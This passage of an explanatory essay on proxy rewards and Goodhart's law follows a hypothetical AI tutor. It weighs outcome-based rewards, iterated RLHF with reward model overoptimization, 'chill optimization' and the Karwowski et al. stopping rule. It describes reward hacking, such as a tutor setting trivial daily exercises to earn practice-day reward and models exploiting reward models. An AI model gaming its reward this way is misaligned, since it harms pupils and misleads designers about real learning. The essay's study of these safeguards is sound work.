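Shi and Knox criticize rewarding intermediate behaviour, but variables upstream of an outcome are often intermediate steps towards it. Their rougher selection procedure does let the designer add reward terms for variables higher in the causal graph when the reward gives the system too little to learn from.

Next-day recall is a safer measure to reward than the number of days on which a pupil practises, even though experiments support spaced practice. A tutor rewarded for practice days could set one trivial exercise a day for a month, whereas recall is at least a result for the pupil. A reasonable rule is to reward results as far downstream as training allows and to avoid rewarding particular teaching techniques.

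The results of Macina and colleagues give this rule some support but also show its limits. Their reward didn't include any teaching technique, yet the tutor came to ask pupils to justify their answers more than twice as often. Under the same reward, the tutor also stopped gradually withdrawing support, a technique that a designer who knew about teaching might have chosen to protect.

Another reply is to predict the final outcome and reward the prediction. The company could follow past pupils for six months and fit a formula such as this invented one:

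predicted retention = 0.10 + 0.40 × (next-day recall) + 0.30 × (new problems) + 0.02 × (days of practice)

Recall and new problems are each scored from 0 to 1. Using data to set the weight of each measure is better than guessing, but the tutor still earns reward for practice itself, which is only a means to learning. Adding ten days of practice raises the prediction by 0.20, as much as raising recall by 50 percentage points, even if the exercises are trivial. A more flexible formula could give credit for days of practice only when the pupil also did well on new problems. With either formula, the company has to keep collecting six-month results and refitting as the tutor's methods change.

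### Redefining the objective

Even all three remedies may not be enough if the company can't follow pupils for six months, or if every available measure is too easy to game. Shi and Knox suggest considering whether to redefine the objective. For example, the company could promise only that pupils will be able to solve the fraction problems in this year's syllabus a month after the lessons, and leave longer retention to the pupils' teachers.

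This is reasonable if the school agrees to it and the tutor's role shrinks to match. Continuing to tell parents that the tutor teaches understanding would be misleading. Asking why the new objective matters may also lead to a better one. If the school wants pupils to be ready for algebra, next year's teacher could test whether they can handle the fractions in an algebra lesson. This measures what the school wants more directly, but the result arrives even later than that of the six-month test.

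### Changing the proxy over time

The company could instead keep the objective and change the proxy as the tutor improves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a version of this that reaches the best possible state under their assumptions. At each point, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the other attributes stay constant. Effort then moves from where it adds least to where it adds most. If five more minutes on explanations would improve understanding more than five minutes on recall, the tutor moves that time from recall to explanations.

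Neth objects that this requires almost everything the designer lacked. Someone must measure every attribute, know how much each one adds to the true value at every stage, and hold constant even those left out of the proxy. Someone with that much information would have little need for a proxy. Neth also rejects the compactness condition on which the result depends, but he accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent harm.

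Developers of language models use a simpler version, in which they collect new human preferences about the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts how much this helps. If training moves the model a distance d from where it started, in k equal rounds, the true score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

where α and β are constants estimated from experiments. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and retraining doesn't remove the regressional errors included in α.

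*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the proxy and the larger model narrowed, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. The most reliable approach was to combine the preference data from every round and restart each time from the original model. Models that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had exploited the reward. For the tutor, this suggests restarting from the original model after each batch of six-month results, so four rounds would take about two years.

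### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers what he calls "chill optimization", in which the designer optimizes the best available proxy, stops if the true value starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy before continuing. The designer only needs to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth finds this approach plausible for both public policy and AI, provided the system lets people switch it off. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the true value might fall from the start.

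Even the direction of change can be hard to know. Neth points out that harm may be delayed and may have other causes. If a tutor starts using a bad method in September, its pupils' retention might not fall until March, and by then the school may also have changed its textbooks. Randomly assigning some pupils to an older version of the tutor would separate the two causes, but the drop might still not appear until March.

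In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a rule for when to stop training that doesn't require observing the true reward. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. Each policy is a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in which the expected return rises. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and follow that boundary, which may lead away from the true reward.

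Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, and training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, training is moving at an angle φ + θ to the true reward, which falls if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The designer should therefore stop training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its maximum rate.

For example, if θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. At 0.4 of that rate, φ is about 66 degrees. The true reward could be 96 degrees from the direction of movement, so continuing might do harm. But it could also be 36 degrees away, in which case stopping would give up a real improvement.

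Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small artificial tasks with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, ordinary training first raised the true reward and then reduced it. The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the task. The rule no longer guarantees this protection if the designer underestimates θ. They suggest estimating θ from expert judgments or another expensive measure of the true reward. For the tutor, the company would have to use six-month results from earlier versions. It would also have to approximate the policy's position in a space far larger than those in the experiments.

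The company can pause training when held-out test scores on new problems or explanations start to fall, which it would know the next day. A method that harms only long-term retention would leave those scores unchanged, so the company should give each new version to only a limited number of pupils until their six-month results arrive.
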